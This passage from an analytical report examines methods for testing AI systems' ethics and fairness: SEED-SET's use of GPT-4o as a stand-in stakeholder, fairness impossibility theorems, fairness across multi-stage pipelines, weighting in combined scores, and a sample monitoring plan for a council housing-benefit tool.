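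*How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the researchers' online explanation of the method, gives the first term as the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2/\eta^2)$ over the outcomes, where $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty and $\eta$ is the measurement noise. An outcome contributes 0.35 if the two are equal and 1.15 if the model's uncertainty is three times the noise.

With invented numbers, three candidates might compare as follows:

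| Candidate | Learning about outcomes | Learning about preferences | Expected score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like earlier tests, good outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlike earlier tests, average outcomes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Like earlier tests, poor outcomes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

SEED-SET would test the second candidate, mainly because of the information the test could provide. After a few similar tests, the two learning terms might fall to 0.1 each, for a total of 0.6, and the first candidate would score higher. Testing therefore begins broadly and gradually concentrates on high-scoring scenarios. In practice, the rule picks two scenarios at a time so that the stakeholder can compare them.

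The third candidate would probably never be tested, which matters a great deal if the tester needs to find poor outcomes.

### Scoring two grid designs

In the grid experiments, GPT-4o played the stakeholder. Parashar and colleagues told it to care first about priority and then about cost, and to ignore fairness and resilience. To check the results, they also wrote a formula that approximates this instruction:

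$$\text{score} = \text{priority} - 0.5 \times \text{cost}$$

SEED-SET had to infer the preferences from GPT-4o's choices without seeing the formula. Applied to two invented designs, it gives:

| | Fairness | Cost | Priority | Resilience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 6.0 − 2.0 = 4.0 |
| Design B | 0.95 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 |

Design A ranks above design B under this formula, even though B costs half as much, distributes voltage more evenly and copes better with faults. A stakeholder who cared about fairness would need a different formula.

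The formula does not quite match the instruction. GPT-4o was told to choose the design with the higher priority, unless the two priorities were within 0.5 of each other, and then to choose the one with the lower cost. For A and B, A is the choice under both methods. But if B had a priority of 5.0 and a cost of 1.0, its score would be 4.5 and it would be chosen under the formula, while GPT-4o would still have to choose A under the instruction.

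The instruction also has a deeper problem, which three more designs illustrate:

| | Priority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design C | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Design D | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Design E | 5.2 | 2.0 |

D beats C because their priorities are close and D is cheaper. E beats D for the same reason. But C beats E because their priorities differ by 0.8. No score can reproduce this cycle, since C would have to score higher than E, E higher than D, and D higher than C. SEED-SET assumes that the stakeholder's choices follow a fixed score, so its main example can violate that assumption.

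The practical effect was probably small. Parashar and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the tested designs in pairs, then ranked them with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for video games. On both grids, the trends in this ranking roughly matched those from the formula.

### Preferred designs and damaging events

A high score does not mean the same thing in every experiment:

| Experiment | What a scenario describes | What earns a high score |
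|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Sites and limits for local power sources | Good service to neglected areas at low cost |
| Fire-rescue drone | Positions of buildings and density of trees | Damage from fire retardant, and a high risk of fire spreading |
| Traffic routing | Start and end of a trip | A long route close to schools and pedestrians |

A high-scoring scenario for the grid is a design the stakeholder would like, while one for the drone or the routing software is an event she would want to avoid. In the fire experiment, GPT-4o is instructed that a more difficult scenario is "more preferred" and that difficulty means damage.

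The grid experiment is therefore closer to a search for good designs than to a test of an AI system, because the scenario consists of the planning decisions themselves and no separate AI planner makes them. In the hiring office, the equivalent would be searching for the ideal shortlist instead of looking for applicants whom the tool treats badly. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* gives the example of finding power plans that leave poorer neighbourhoods more prone to outages, but the criterion in the grid experiment would lead the search away from such plans. A tester could find them by asking for low priority instead, or could compare an AI planner's choice with the best designs that SEED-SET discovers.

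The other two experiments search for scenarios with bad outcomes, which are not necessarily caused by the system's mistakes. The risk of fire spreading depends on how close together the buildings are, which the drone cannot change. A trip across the whole map is long whichever route the software picks. The fire score does not count damage that results from the drone's decision not to spray, so the search does not specifically favour scenarios in which the drone leaves buildings to burn.

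The project's military funding may explain the interest in difficult scenarios. The paper credits DARPA, the US defence research agency, without naming a programme. But Saab announced that it and MIT had won a contract under DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of situations for autonomous systems. Two of the paper's authors, Devesh Upadhyay of Saab and Chuchu Fan of MIT, help lead the project. DARPA awarded seven such contracts, each for a different approach, and describes the programme as assessing ethics for autonomous weapons (DARPA, 2024).

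### Results against rival methods

Parashar and colleagues ran each experiment five times from different random starting points. The simplest method they compared with theirs chose scenarios at random. Three others came from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). One of these used a single Gaussian process to predict preferences directly from scenarios, and the other two searched for a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios.

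SEED-SET scored highest on both grids. The single Gaussian process also beat random choice on the small grid of five buses, but it failed on the larger grid. This supports the decision to use two models, since the larger grid has 40 settings but only four outcomes. SEED-SET also beat random choice and the single model in the routing experiment.

The comparison with the two boundary methods is less convincing. As the paper acknowledges, they aim to predict preferences accurately, whereas SEED-SET aims to find high-scoring scenarios. According to the appendix, one of them worked quickly and efficiently with its exploration setting at zero, but the main results use 0.3. Using zero might have given that method an unfair advantage, however, because it received the scoring formula that SEED-SET had to infer.

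BOPE, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also models outcomes and preferences separately. The researchers tried four versions of it on the small grid. The best improved in much the same way as SEED-SET but levelled off at a lower score. They did not test BOPE on the larger grid, where SEED-SET's advantage over the other methods was greatest.

In the fire experiment, the researchers also tested the selection rule with parts removed. The rule did worse with only the two learning terms than with only the expected score. It did best with all three, but only modestly better than with the expected score alone, so most of the benefit came from choosing scenarios with high expected scores.

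The paper's main result is that SEED-SET finds "up to" twice as many optimal test cases as competing methods, which MIT News reports as more than twice as many. "Optimal" means in the top tenth by the researchers' formula. If a competing method found 10 such scenarios, SEED-SET found at most 20 with the same number of tests. That would be a saving when each test is expensive. But the researchers wrote both the instruction for GPT-4o and the formula that imitates it, so the result shows how efficiently SEED-SET can find what someone has already specified.

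The other headline figure, 1.25 times the coverage, is harder to interpret. The coverage score adds up the standard deviations of the tested scenarios, so a method can raise it by testing only extreme values. If a setting runs from 0 to 1, tests spread evenly across the range have a standard deviation of 0.29, while tests placed half at 0 and half at 1 have a standard deviation of 0.50. Also, only nine of the 30 numbers in each fire scenario affect the outcomes, so varying the other 21 would not help test the drone.

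### Changing the stakeholder

If SEED-SET learns preferences, stakeholders with different preferences should lead it to different scenarios. Parashar and colleagues tested this on the larger grid with one stakeholder who cared mainly about priority and another who cared mainly about cost. The best scenario for the first stakeholder was high in both priority and cost, and the best for the second was low in both, so SEED-SET passed this basic test.

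A second version had four stakeholders: a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. GPT-4o received a list of the outcomes each stakeholder cared about and had to choose the design that best balanced their values. When both operators cared about cost, the search settled on cheap designs that served neglected areas poorly. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's list, both priority and cost rose.

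The direction of the change makes sense, but its size depends on how GPT-4o weighs the four groups. Real stakeholders might argue, make concessions or reject the result. The experiment includes no such negotiation, so it cannot show whether the compromise would satisfy anyone.

### Fixed systems, complete lists and stable preferences

The first of SEED-SET's three stated assumptions is that the system and the range of possible scenarios stay the same during testing. This rules out the changes that continuous testing needs to detect, such as a provider's update or a new group of applicants.

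Using two models may make this less of a problem. If a provider updates the system, the tester would have to relearn how scenarios lead to outcomes. But the stakeholder's preferences between outcomes could stay the same, so the second model might remain usable. The paper does not test this, although doing so would be simple.

The second assumption is that the tester knows every relevant outcome in advance and can measure it. Fan told MIT News that the team wanted to discover "the unknown unknowns". SEED-SET can find an unexpected combination of settings that produces a bad result, but only if one of the chosen outcomes measures that result. If nobody records which households depend on electrical medical equipment, the search will not reveal a plan that endangers them. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list of outcomes can make the tests inaccurate.

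The third assumption is that stakeholders answer truthfully and have a fixed ethical view. They may not answer truthfully when they have something to gain. For example, a data centre operator that wants cheap electricity could exaggerate how much it cares about cost.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answers when asked repeatedly which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Across two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people changed their answers to controversial choices about 10–18% of the time. They hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed, and they were less consistent when they found a choice difficult.

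SEED-SET can tolerate occasional inconsistent answers because its formula treats each answer as a probability, but a lasting change of mind is a bigger problem. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose moral preferences changed during questioning. A method that chose its questions with a Gaussian process recovered quickly when there were few features. With many features and a drastic change, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on the old answers. SEED-SET's second model considers only a few outcomes, which should help, but a tester who ran it for years would still need a way to discard outdated judgements.

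### GPT-4o in place of people

The researchers used a language model partly because people become tired and inconsistent when they compare hundreds or thousands of scenarios. In their online explanation, they add that language models are consistent and that a tester can replace the model with real people at any time.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o compared a few numbers using a rule it was given. A few lines of code could have done this without mistakes, so the task provides little evidence about people. A language model becomes useful when the criterion is too vague to program, such as an instruction to balance four groups fairly, but then the result depends on how the model interprets "fairly".

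Parashar and colleagues checked whether the fire results changed with the wording of the instructions, the choice among three OpenAI models, or the randomness of the answers. The average scores stayed between 5.2 and 5.4, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. The results are therefore stable, but the model's scores could still differ from those of the people it stands in for.

One experiment did use human data, but the data covered how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne, not their ethical judgements. GPT-4o saw the details of 12 travellers and had to judge which of two new profiles was more likely to prefer flying. The profiles it picked resembled real air travellers in travel time and party size, but their average waiting time was nearly twice as long. The researchers blame their simulator, which produced long waits too often.

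Other studies have directly compared language models' ethical judgements with people's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several models the same 14 choices between patients that an earlier study had given to people. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, compared with only 3.0% for GPT-4o. The models usually agreed with the majority of people when two patients differed only in age or drinking habits, but sometimes disagreed when they differed only in number of dependent relatives. A tester who relied on GPT-4o would therefore underestimate how much people disagree.

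In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether they had received a fair share of some goods, using the same cases that 150 people had judged. The models' answers matched the corresponding person's 55–67% of the time. Random guessing would match about half, since each answer amounts to fair or unfair. No model could match everyone, because people disagree with each other. Agreement was highest when a share was very small or very large. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent model, matched 61% of answers, fewer than the much smaller Phi-4, so newer models will not necessarily match people's judgements better.

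Some of the evidence is positive. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that language models choose between two homeless households to help in broadly the same way as ordinary people do. Dickerson and colleagues brought models closer to people's choices by training them further on a small number of human decisions. When Han and colleagues tried this, however, the models mostly learned to repeat the most common answer.

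Language models can also be inconsistent, contrary to the researchers' online explanation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries, then chose again with the order reversed. Their verdicts changed in 24–53% of pairs, depending on the model. Random choices would change in about 50%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had models choose the easier of two texts, found this problem mostly in pairs that were close in difficulty.

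Comparing numbers by a clear rule is easier than judging texts, so GPT-4o was probably more consistent in the SEED-SET experiments than it is when judging texts. But the second term of the selection rule favours comparisons whose result is uncertain, and these will often be close. Asking about each pair in both orders would be an easy way to check consistency, but the paper does not report doing this.

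The paper cites *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) to support using language models as stand-ins for people. In that study, a language model asks an auction bidder what she wants and then bids for her, so she still supplies the preferences. The experiments also used language models to simulate bidders. *LILO* (2025) uses a language model to translate a person's remarks into preferences. Either approach could reduce the number of comparisons people have to make while keeping them involved in the process.

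Removing real participants creates a political problem as well as a statistical one. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites a warning that simulated participants can create an illusion of involvement while silencing the real ones. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a review of 63 studies that used simulated people, which found that only 35% of the studies reported anything about whether the simulated people were representative. A grid operator could truthfully announce that its tests had considered a community advocate's values even though no such advocate had taken part.

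### What SEED-SET adds to continuous testing

SEED-SET combines measured outcomes with people's judgements, which most ethics metrics keep separate. This is an advance on the isolated metrics that Parashar and colleagues criticise. SEED-SET records several outcomes separately and lets each stakeholder weigh them differently, whereas *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) combines many observations of a drone into readiness scores by taking minimums and averages.

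The method is less clearly system-level. The experiments simulate a grid, a drone and a routing program, but not operators who might overrule these systems or follow them too readily. Engineers can simulate a grid because they know the physics. The hiring office has no such model of its recruiters, so it could not test thousands of invented applicant pools to see who reaches an interview. It could still use the second half of the method by asking recruiters and applicants to compare pairs of real monthly results.

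Even then, the comparisons would not supply a criterion for what is acceptable. If a stakeholder prefers an impact ratio of 0.60 to one of 0.50, SEED-SET can infer that 0.60 is better, but not that both ratios are unacceptable. According to the online explanation, the method leaves people to decide whether a system is ethical.

SEED-SET also has no schedule for testing and no procedure for responding to bad results. MIT News describes it as a way to find problems before deployment. An organisation could run it again after every update, but if it used a hosted language model as the judge, the provider might change that model too. A different result could then come from a change in either the system or the judge. Repeating a saved set of old comparisons before each round would help to distinguish the two causes.

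The researchers still need to run a user study to find out whether the scenarios help people make real decisions. The study could also test the weakest part of the method by comparing GPT-4o's choices with those of the residents, operators and officials it represents.

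## Why the metrics do not add up

The six cases differ in nearly everything a tester has to decide. The two laws make up one case but have separate rows here.

| Case | Measured quantity | Level | How often | Criterion | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Impact ratios by sex and race | Mostly the tool | Yearly | None | Independent auditor | No required action |
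| EU AI Act | Compliance with the Act, no set fairness metric | AI system in use | Throughout its lifetime | No number | Provider, with data from the employer | Suspension, incident report |
| Barcelona's hiring service | Shortlisting and hiring rates | Whole process, with gaps | Once, for 2017–2022 | Ratio of 0.80 | Outside auditor | None set |
| Language models | Investment gaps between invented founders | Model alone | Three rounds in 13 months | None | University researcher | None set |
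| Automated monitors | Parity, error rates, drift | Mostly the model | Each release, then regular windows | Limits such as 0.05 or 0.10 | The operator's software | Blocked release, retraining or alert |
| Meta's housing ads | Gap between actual and eligible audience | Live ad delivery | Every four months | Share of ads within 10% and 5% | Consultant paid by Meta | Explanation, court possible after two misses |
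| SEED-SET | Simulated outcomes and preferences | Simulated system | One round of testing | None, only a ranking | GPT-4o in place of stakeholders | None set |

Only the automated monitors and Meta's settlement have a schedule, a criterion and a response, and neither covers what staff do with a model's output. The Barcelona audit does, but it happened only once. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, compares that audit with other work on fairness and concludes that none of it amounts to "a portable fairness certificate".

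Ethics metrics are hard to combine, whether by taking the best entry from each column or by converting every result into points and averaging them. Some of the obstacles are mathematical, while others come from missing records, weak incentives or a choice between values.

### Equal predictive value against equal error rates

An employer could reasonably want a shortlisting tool to have both equal predictive value and equal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool cannot have both when the groups' base rates differ. The base rate, $p$, is the share of a group that is actually suitable. One equation is enough to prove it:

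$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

PPV is the predictive value. TPR and FPR, the true and false positive rates, are the shares of suitable and unsuitable people whom the tool shortlists. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups and $p$ is not, FPR has to differ. Here is an invented case with 100 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
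|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Shortlisted and suitable | 40 | 16 |
| Shortlisted but unsuitable | 10 | 4 |
| Predictive value | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

An unsuitable person from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. The provider could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the same as group A's, by shortlisting 12 more unsuitable people from group B, but then only 16 of the 32 people shortlisted from that group would be suitable.

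Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Scores should be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be suitable. Suitable people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unsuitable people. Call those two averages $y$ and $x$. If scores are accurate, a group's average score equals its base rate, so for base rates of 50% and 20%:

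$$0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 \qquad 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2$$

The only solution is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so the tool must never make a mistake. If the base rates are equal, an imperfect tool can also meet the three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing between people. The proof does not depend on how the scores arise, so it applies to human recruiters too.

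Both papers discuss COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The software's maker replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if predictive values and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so both sides could be right about the numbers. If a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates adds an average of 3.6 months to the sentences of people in the higher-rate group who would not have reoffended.

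The heart disease pipeline that Hossain and colleagues built runs into a related conflict, because its release gate requires demographic parity and equal error rates, each to within 0.05. When error rates are equal, the gap in positive predictions is

$$(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{difference in base rates}$$

Disease rates for men and women differed by at least 31 percentage points, so a model could pass the gate only if its true positive rate was at most about 0.32 higher than its false positive rate, even if it used every tolerance in full. Such a model might detect 66% of sick patients and wrongly flag 34% of healthy ones, which would make it of little use to a cardiologist.

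### When the conflict is small

The theorems prove that a conflict exists, but its size depends on the data. If the base rates in the shortlist example were 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, a difference most employers could accept. Better predictions also reduce the conflict. With a predictive value and true positive rate of 0.98, even base rates of 50% and 20% lead to false positive rates of only 2% and 0.5%. This fits the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

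Demographic parity is an exception, because even a flawless tool violates it when base rates differ.

Context can settle some of these conflicts. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Courts also have more reason than employers to insist on equal false positive rates, because a defendant wrongly labelled high-risk may lose his freedom, while an applicant wrongly shortlisted gains an interview.

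This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make fairness metrics pointless. It is less helpful when people disagree about the context. ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS argued about the same software in the same courts but chose different metrics.

### Fair stages, unfair process

Suppose a hiring process has five stages (search, screening, shortlist, interview and offer), and group B gets through each one at 95% of group A's rate. Every stage comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. For the whole process, the impact ratio is

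$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

After four stages it would still be 0.81. A five per cent difference at one stage is also small enough for an auditor to dismiss as chance.

In Barcelona the opposite happened. Women made up similar shares of registered and hired candidates, even though the ratio for full-time shortlists was 0.758. So a bad result for one part does not show that the whole is unfair either. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that both can happen in general. They mostly define fairness for individuals, meaning that people with similar qualifications should have similar chances, but they extend their results to groups.

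In one of their examples, two colleges use the same admissions rule. Everyone in group B has average qualifications and a 75% chance at each college. In group A, half the students are excellent and always get in, while the other half are weaker and have a 50% chance. Each college therefore admits 75% of both groups. But if everyone applies to both colleges, 93.75% of group B and only 87.5% of group A get at least one offer. A regulator who audited each college separately would find equal admission rates and miss this gap.

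Competition between fair systems can also produce an unfair result. For example, an employer's software might bid half the time to show a job ad to each of two equally qualified people, a man and a woman. A shop selling household goods bids to show its ad to the woman 60% of the time and to the man 20%, because she is more likely to buy, and it always outbids the employer. The man then sees the job ad 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5) and the woman 20% (0.4 × 0.5).

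To fix this, Dwork and Ilvento propose that the platform first draw at random which advertiser may bid for a person. If each advertiser had equal odds of being drawn, the man and the woman would each see the job ad 25% of the time. However, the employer would reach fewer people in total, a drawback that also appeared in the outside test of Meta's system.

Other repairs can hide the problem. If the employer raises its bids for women until men and women see the ad equally often, it may reach only the women the shop isn't trying to reach, and mothers may still never see the ad. The targets in Meta's settlement covered only sex and estimated race, so a housing ad could have met them all without being shown to a single mother, even though US housing law also protects families with children.

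Impact ratios multiply exactly across stages, provided that each stage counts only the people who passed the one before. Combining equal error rates across stages requires a stronger assumption. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) showed in *Fair Pipelines* that their fairness ratios multiply across two stages if both stages judge people by the same final standard, such as suitability for the job. In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 equally qualified people from a minority apply for two jobs, and the employer interviews 20 of them. Tripling minority applicants' chances relative to the majority's, at either the interview or the hiring stage, raises the expected number of minority hires from 0.2 to 0.5.

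The assumption fails if the first stage selects for something else, such as a good CV. Suppose 90% of suitable people in group A have a good CV, but only 60% in group B do. An employer that interviews everyone with a good CV and hires every suitable interviewee applies the same rule to both groups at each stage, but it hires suitable people from group B at only two-thirds of the rate for group A.

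In practice, the stages may not even have comparable metrics. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring tools after release, gives example metrics for different stages, including a group's share of the candidate pool, the attention its members receive because of their place in a ranking, and demographic parity in the outcome. Multiplying a pool share by an attention score does not produce an impact ratio.

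Some processes also make one person's chances depend on who else was selected, as when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) found that unfairness in such processes can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that simple audits miss it. To guarantee fairness, whoever designs one stage has to account for the other.

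### Weights that no metric supplies

Suppose an employer is choosing between two tools that have scores from 0 to 1 for fairness and privacy:

| | Fairness | Privacy | Equal weights | 70% fairness, 30% privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Tool 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Tool 2 ranks first with equal weights, but tool 1 does once fairness gets more than about 57% of the weight. The definitions of an impact ratio and a privacy budget don't determine which weighting is right.

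Even putting the metrics on a common scale implicitly weights them. A tool that uses one kilowatt-hour might score 0.9 for energy if the scale runs from 0 to 10 kilowatt-hours, but 0.5 if it runs from 0 to 2. A provider could change which tool ranks first by choosing a different range, without changing the official weights.

*ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) attempts a combined test anyway. Its Ethical Robustness Testing System rates each possible action from 0 to 1 on 22 dimensions, including harm to others, discrimination, privacy and reversibility. It then alters some of the ratings to imitate manipulation, such as corporate spin or pressure from an authority, and checks whether a model still chooses the same action. Six models each faced 50 dilemmas with five alterations per dilemma, for a total of 1,500 tests. The final score is the plain average of five parts: consistency, resistance to severe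 alterations, resistance in the fairness tests, resistance in the harm tests, and stable confidence.

The last column below recalculates the score after moving a tenth of the total weight from fairness to confidence.

| Model | Fairness | Confidence | Final score | With weights moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Rule-based program | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.907 | 0.905 |
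| Learning-based program | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Virtue-ethics program | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| Preference-based program | 0.720 | 0.994 | 0.852 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.737 | 0.741 |

The best and worst models keep their places, but the rule-based program falls from second to fourth. Chaudhari reports that the rankings stayed the same under other weights, but that check varied the weights in a separate index of how much each decision changed, not the five equal weights in the final score.

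The final score also had little influence on the verdicts. The rule-based program scored 0.907 and passed for healthcare, hiring and general use, while the learning-based one scored 0.901 and failed all three because it had too many critical failures. It makes sense not to let good results elsewhere cancel out a critical failure, but this means the difference in verdicts came from the critical failures rather than the average score.

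A more basic problem is that ERTS counts an unchanged decision as a success, even though its alterations can move a dimension by as much as half the scale. If a treatment turns out to be far more harmful than a medical system first assumed, the system should change its recommendation. A model that ignored the numbers would look perfectly robust. Gemini never changed its decision in 250 tests. Chaudhari checked that Gemini chose different actions in different dilemmas, but acknowledges that the model's reasoning may be partly independent of the numbers.

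The choice of dimensions is another judgement. Chaudhari tried a version with 25 and dropped environmental impact, cultural sensitivity and harm to future generations because they hardly varied across the dilemmas. This is a sensible way to shorten a test, but the environment is missing because of the dilemmas Chaudhari used, not because anyone decided it matters less.

SEED-SET improves on this by inferring the weights from a stakeholder's choices. But when Parashar and colleagues used it with two simulated stakeholders, they got opposite kinds of power grid, so an operator who wants a single total still has to decide whose preferences count and by how much.

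### Measuring the wrong thing well

A tester can calculate a metric correctly and still learn little about the quality it is supposed to represent. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made this argument in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), using the concept of construct validity from the social sciences. Developers cannot directly observe a patient's need or an applicant's suitability, so they have to infer it from something they can observe, and they should be able to justify that inference.

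The best-known failure is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in 2019, and Ragnedda and Ruiu summarise the case in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). The algorithm predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

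In a hypothetical example, hospitals spend $10,000 a year on a white patient and $7,000 on a Black patient who is just as ill. An algorithm predicts both amounts exactly, and everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 gets extra care. Only the white patient qualifies. But the algorithm predicts cost perfectly in both groups, so its error rates and predictive values are equal across them. It also satisfies all three conditions set by Kleinberg and colleagues, since perfect prediction is one of their exceptions. An auditor would discover the problem only by asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

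Validity also depends on which outcome the tester measures. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites research on ride-hailing by Mejia and Parker (2021). After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, the discrimination that earlier studies had found at the request stage disappeared, but it appeared in cancellations after drivers had accepted. The bias in DeepSeek's models similarly moved from the amounts to the funding decision.

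A system can also improve on a metric without becoming fairer. Facchini describes an experiment by Botelho and Wang (2026) in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them any more likely to win. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026) on hiring data that the researchers had resampled to equalise base rates. The usual metrics suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies.

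The hiring cases also have validity problems, such as the median cutoff in New York's audits and the lack of skills data in Galdón-Clavell's audit.

### What better records and incentives could change

More data cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria, although better predictions can reduce parts of it. The results on composition are less restrictive in practice. They show that separate tests of a process's parts are not enough to judge the whole, but an employer can measure the whole process directly. The obstacle is that the data needed is missing and contracts do not require anyone to share it.

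Making a metric more valid also takes data and effort. A health system can ask doctors to assess need instead of relying on bills, though that costs more. Suitability for a job is harder to measure, because an employer would have to hire some of the people it would normally reject to see how they perform.

More data would not supply weights or criteria. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) points out that fairness benchmarks contain no label for whether a disparity should trigger a response. In place of that label, the paper resamples the test data many times and checks whether the recommendation stays the same. This can keep an employer from reacting to noise, but the paper states that a stable recommendation may still be morally or legally wrong.

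Incentives make this worse. When several defensible metrics disagree, a provider can wait for the results and advertise the one that looks best. Some New York employers kept their audits private, and Meta balanced job ads less than housing ads, though no theorem required them to.

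## What a combined method would have to contain

An organisation is less able to pick flattering results if it decides, before testing, what it will measure, which results count as failures and who has to act on them. A combined method could consist of those decisions and a procedure for following them, without merging fairness, privacy and speed into one score.

In this invented example, a town council receives 1,000 claims for housing benefit a month, 100 of them from people who need an interpreter. A software company supplies a tool that reads each claim. The tool puts simple claims on a fast track, where a caseworker decides within days, and sends the rest for a full check. It also refers some claims to the fraud team.

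### From harms to named decision-makers

The council first lists the harms people could suffer. For each harm, it records the hazard that could lead to it, a metric with a criterion, and the person who must respond to a bad result.

| Harm | Hazard | Metric and criterion | Who decides | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant falls behind on rent while waiting | Complete claims sit in the queue | Complete claims undecided after 21 days: at most 7% | Head of benefits | Claims the tool wrongly marks as incomplete |
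| People who need an interpreter wait longer than others | The tool fast-tracks fewer of their claims | Impact ratio for the fast track: at least 0.80 | Equality manager | Whether the claims were equally simple |
| An honest claimant faces a fraud investigation | The tool refers one group more often | One group's referral rate: at most 1.25 times the other's | Fraud manager | How investigators treat people |
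| A stranger reads a claimant's bank statements | Too many staff can open the files | Files opened by staff not working on the claim: none | Data protection officer | Copies that the provider holds |
| A claimant gives up on a valid claim | Letters are hard to understand | No metric, only a review of complaints and calls | Complaints manager | |

The last column follows advice from Rismani and colleagues, who want testers to state what a metric does not capture. The first row draws on Ragnedda and Ruiu, who point out that a system can cut an institution's costs by passing delays, paperwork and appeals on to the people it serves. They argue that auditors should count these burdens as part of the system's performance.

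A real document would name the people responsible and their deputies instead of giving job titles, because unclear responsibility is one of the most common problems in this field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 30 of which reported organisational or skill gaps such as split ownership of monitoring.

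Claimants and caseworkers should help write the list, since they know where claims go wrong. Companies usually ask users much later. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI, found that users mostly test finished features and rarely influence the original design.

### Linked records and logged versions

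Each claim keeps the same number from submission to appeal. The council uses it to link the tool's score and route, any change a caseworker made and why, the date the claim was complete, the decision, and any complaint. Without these links, the council could count fast-tracked claims and late decisions but could not tell whether they affected the same people. Galdón-Clavell recommends this kind of record, which Barcelona Activa lacked.

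Each record must also include the version of the tool that handled the claim, including its settings. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a national science agency, most of whom kept a version history of their code. But an AI system also changes when someone alters its data, model or configuration, so Lu and colleagues recommend versioning these together with the code. If the council's provider raises the fast-track cutoff from 0.70 to 0.75, for example, it has changed the system even if the code stays the same.

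### Monitors, test claims and complaints

Three kinds of testing run side by side. Automatic monitors add up small weekly excesses in the metrics. Before each new version goes live, the council tests it on a stored set of made-up claims. The claims come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a payslip is a translation. A search method like SEED-SET could suggest more cases. Finally, one member of staff reads every complaint, plus 30 randomly chosen claims a month from people who did not complain.

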